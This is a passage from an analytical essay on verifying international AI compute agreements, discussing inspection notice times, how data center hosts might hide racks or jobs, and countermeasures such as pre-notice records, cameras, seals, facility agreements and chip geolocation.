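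Filling gaps takes time too, unless the host has prepared beforehand, as the defendants in the American smuggling case allegedly did with their replicas of Supermicro servers. Prosecutors also accuse them of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). If a host keeps replicas in a storeroom, C includes only the time it takes to move them into place.

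### Evidence that disappears in minutes

The model has no solution when the limit is on how accelerators are used, because C is then a matter of minutes while P is still hours. Staff in another city can quickly stop or move a training run. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit line can copy in under three minutes. The data needed to resume training might be eight times as large and take about 21 minutes.

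Arriving unannounced does not help much, because the entry checks in the example visit took 20 minutes, long enough to stop every job in the building and start permitted ones. Stopping the jobs might cause a dip in the hall's power use just after the notice arrived, but a dip is weak evidence, and the host could prevent it by starting the permitted jobs immediately.

Evidence of use therefore has to exist before the host learns of the inspection, in a form the host cannot alter. The hashes and power recordings described in earlier sections could serve this purpose. Inspectors would also need such a record to enforce any ban on stopping or moving jobs during the notice period.

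Large equipment is much harder to hide. To disguise a hall's power supply or cooling, a host would have to remove transformers, pipes or cooling towers, often in view of satellites. The table gives rough judgments, not measurements.

| What the host wants to hide | Time it might need | What would preserve the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A running job | Minutes | Records made before the notice |
| Files and logs | Minutes to hours | Hashes that the inspectors already hold |
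| Cables linking scattered racks | Hours | Seals and earlier photographs |
| Twenty racks | Hours | Exit monitoring |
| A room, behind a false wall | Days | An agreed floor plan |
| Power and cooling equipment | Weeks or months | Satellite images and earlier visits |
| A whole building | Months or longer | Satellite images |

Inspectors do not need surprise to check the last two items. The IAEA checks a nuclear site's design during construction, operation and closure, and periodically compares the declared design with what inspectors see. Inspectors can visit storage and control rooms, and often come while operations are suspended and more of the site is accessible. Data center inspectors could do the same on dates that suit the operator. They would learn how much equipment the building can power, but not whether the host is using that capacity for something forbidden.

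A false wall is a harder case. A crew might build a simple one within the 120 hours of the chemical timetable, so inspectors should agree on a floor plan with the host well before they need it.

### Preparing before there is an inspection

The safest way to shorten the notice is to reduce P, because an honest host loses little protection. Much of the work can happen before anyone announces a visit. In a facility agreement, the two sides settle in advance how inspectors will move around a site and which areas the host may protect. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors on a challenge inspection of a declared site have unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets. The host still has to negotiate access to anything beyond them.

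The nuclear protocol also lets the IAEA and a state settle in advance how it will be applied. If either wants written arrangements, they have 90 days to agree on them. The IAEA may use its rights in the meantime, so a state cannot keep inspectors out by prolonging the talks.

A facility agreement for a data hall might include the floor plan, the route, the design of the covers and the names of people who can act as escorts. It could also record customers' consent to inspection and require inspectors to complete safety training before any visit. The host would store the covers in the hall. On the day of a visit, its staff would only have to put them up, log off the screens and fetch the keys. If ten crews could do this in 80 minutes, two hours' notice would be enough.

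Operators would have several reasons to object to the agreement. It would put the hall's layout and the location of its secrets in one place, where a thief or saboteur could use both. Operators would also have to keep trained escorts available at night and on weekends. And the agreement, like the host's own list of secrets, would need updating as the hardware changed. The two sides could reduce the first problem by describing the protective measures in general terms, such as "a strip over the customer label on every rack", and keeping the list of sensitive racks at the site. Reviewing the agreement yearly and reporting any major change immediately would help keep it up to date.

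Inspectors object that if an agreement names a room they may never enter, a violator will know where to put its accelerators. The agreement should therefore specify how the host will show that each protected area contains nothing prohibited, rather than exempt the area from inspection. During the notice period, the host's staff should not open servers, unplug cables or move racks except to repair something that has failed, and they should record any such repair.

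### Freezing the site

Inspectors can also make C longer by preventing equipment from leaving. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors guard the exits of an undeclared site for up to 72 hours before they enter, but the guarding starts too late. In a data center, recording should start when the notice arrives. Cameras that the inspectors have already installed at the loading dock and the hall's doors could do this automatically. The host could then have a day to prepare the inside of the hall without being able to remove equipment unrecorded.

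As precedents for such cameras, Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAEA's surveillance cameras, which sit in housings that reveal tampering, and the cameras that United Nations inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. They recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who blocks one appears on the other's recording. Each camera should also contain a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, because AI can now generate convincing live video of a hall that does not exist. They also suggest a technique from nuclear inspections, laser scanners that detect movement across an invisible boundary.

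Someone also has to look at the recordings. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed two people moving labels onto the replicas (Fortune, 2026). The replicas later fooled the Commerce Department anyway, according to prosecutors. If inspectors had received the footage before their visit, they would presumably have known what to look for.

Operators would worry that cameras might reveal their hardware, their customers' visits and the movements of their guards. Cameras that point only at exits would capture less of this. The footage could also stay in a sealed recorder on the site. The two sides would open it together only after an inspection began, and would view only the footage recorded since the notice. But the host would have to trust a foreign device inside its fence, and inspectors would have to trust a recorder that the host's staff could reach.

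Seals are cheaper than cameras but less convenient in a working hall. The nuclear protocol allows inspectors to apply them during some visits. If the containment of nuclear material changes unexpectedly and someone could have removed some of it as a result, the state must report the change to the IAEA within 72 hours. That deadline would be too long for a data hall, since two crews could remove 192 racks in that time at the rate assumed above.

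Staff would also have to break seals on racks to make repairs, about twice a week in the example hall for faulty accelerators alone. If a technician had to wait for an inspector each time, faulty machines would stand idle. Seals would be more practical on doors that staff rarely use and cables that should not change. A seal on a fire door must break easily in an emergency.

Under nuclear inspection agreements, a state normally tells the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares a large shipment of nuclear material for export, so that inspectors can check and seal it. An AI agreement could require similar notice before any large group of accelerators left a declared hall. Removing a truckload of racks on the day of an inspection notice would then be a violation, whatever was in them. The rule would need an exception for removing a few faulty chips at a time, and operators might still resent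 disclosing their upgrade plans two weeks early.

Stopping all traffic would be too disruptive. An inspection at an undeclared site could last eight and a half days if the host used its full 120 hours of preparation time and the inspectors then stayed for 84. A data center that could not ship or receive parts for that long might run short of replacements. The chemical weapons rules instead let inspectors look into departing vehicles under managed access, and forbid them to hamper normal operations unreasonably. For private cars, the simplest solution might be to have staff park outside the perimeter and go through a bag check when they leave. This would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and a host might reasonably insist that its own guards do the searching while inspectors watch.

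Inspectors can preserve some surprise after they enter. Tucker's summary advises them to name only the buildings they will inspect on the first day and to post people at those they plan to inspect later. At a data center, they could announce the hall in advance but choose each rack only when they are ready to open it. This would not disadvantage an honest host that had already covered every rack in the same way.

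### Monitoring instead of surprise

Some AI proposals avoid giving the host advance notice by keeping inspectors or instruments at the site all the time. The draft by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, though better devices on the chips might later allow fewer inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends continuous monitoring if there is a worry that the host could move chips and use them between routine visits. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include tamper-proof cameras and six include challenge inspections, so at least three include both.

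Chips can also report roughly where they are. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which a server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which proves its identity in its reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They say that a rudimentary version already exists for Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own.

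This would help inspectors notice accelerators moved abroad, but not ones moved to a warehouse across town. Chips also stop replying when unplugged, so if 1,600 went silent just after an inspection notice, inspectors would have good reason to hurry. But the system would cover only chips that the host had registered, and the 20 doubtful racks contain undeclared ones. A host might also deceive the system by using a faster connection or taking control of one of the servers.

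Monitoring what chips do would come closer to solving the problem of software that the host can remove before inspectors arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a secure processor beside each accelerator that could save snapshots of its memory, inside an enclosure that would destroy the accelerator if anyone tampered with it. The paper estimated in 2024 that one version could probably be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Inspectors could then examine the previous month's work even if the host had stopped everything on the morning of the inspection.

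Hosts have more reason to resist this than an occasional visit. An enclosure that misread a repair as tampering could destroy expensive hardware and interrupt customers' work. A monitoring device connected to every accelerator would be an attractive target for spies, and the host could not easily prove that the other side had not built in a secret way to control it. Resident inspectors would also learn the site's routines and weak points over time, which visitors on a 75-minute tour could not. Some operators might therefore prefer unannounced visits, despite the disruption.

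None of these systems works at a site that the host has not declared, because nobody has installed anything there. Inspectors still need to arrive at short notice, and an innocent owner still needs time to find out what is happening. An AI agreement could meet both needs by setting two deadlines. Inspectors already stationed in the country might reach the exits within two hours of the notice, and the owner could then have a day or more to prepare the rooms. This would keep the owner from removing the racks, but not from transferring software off the site.
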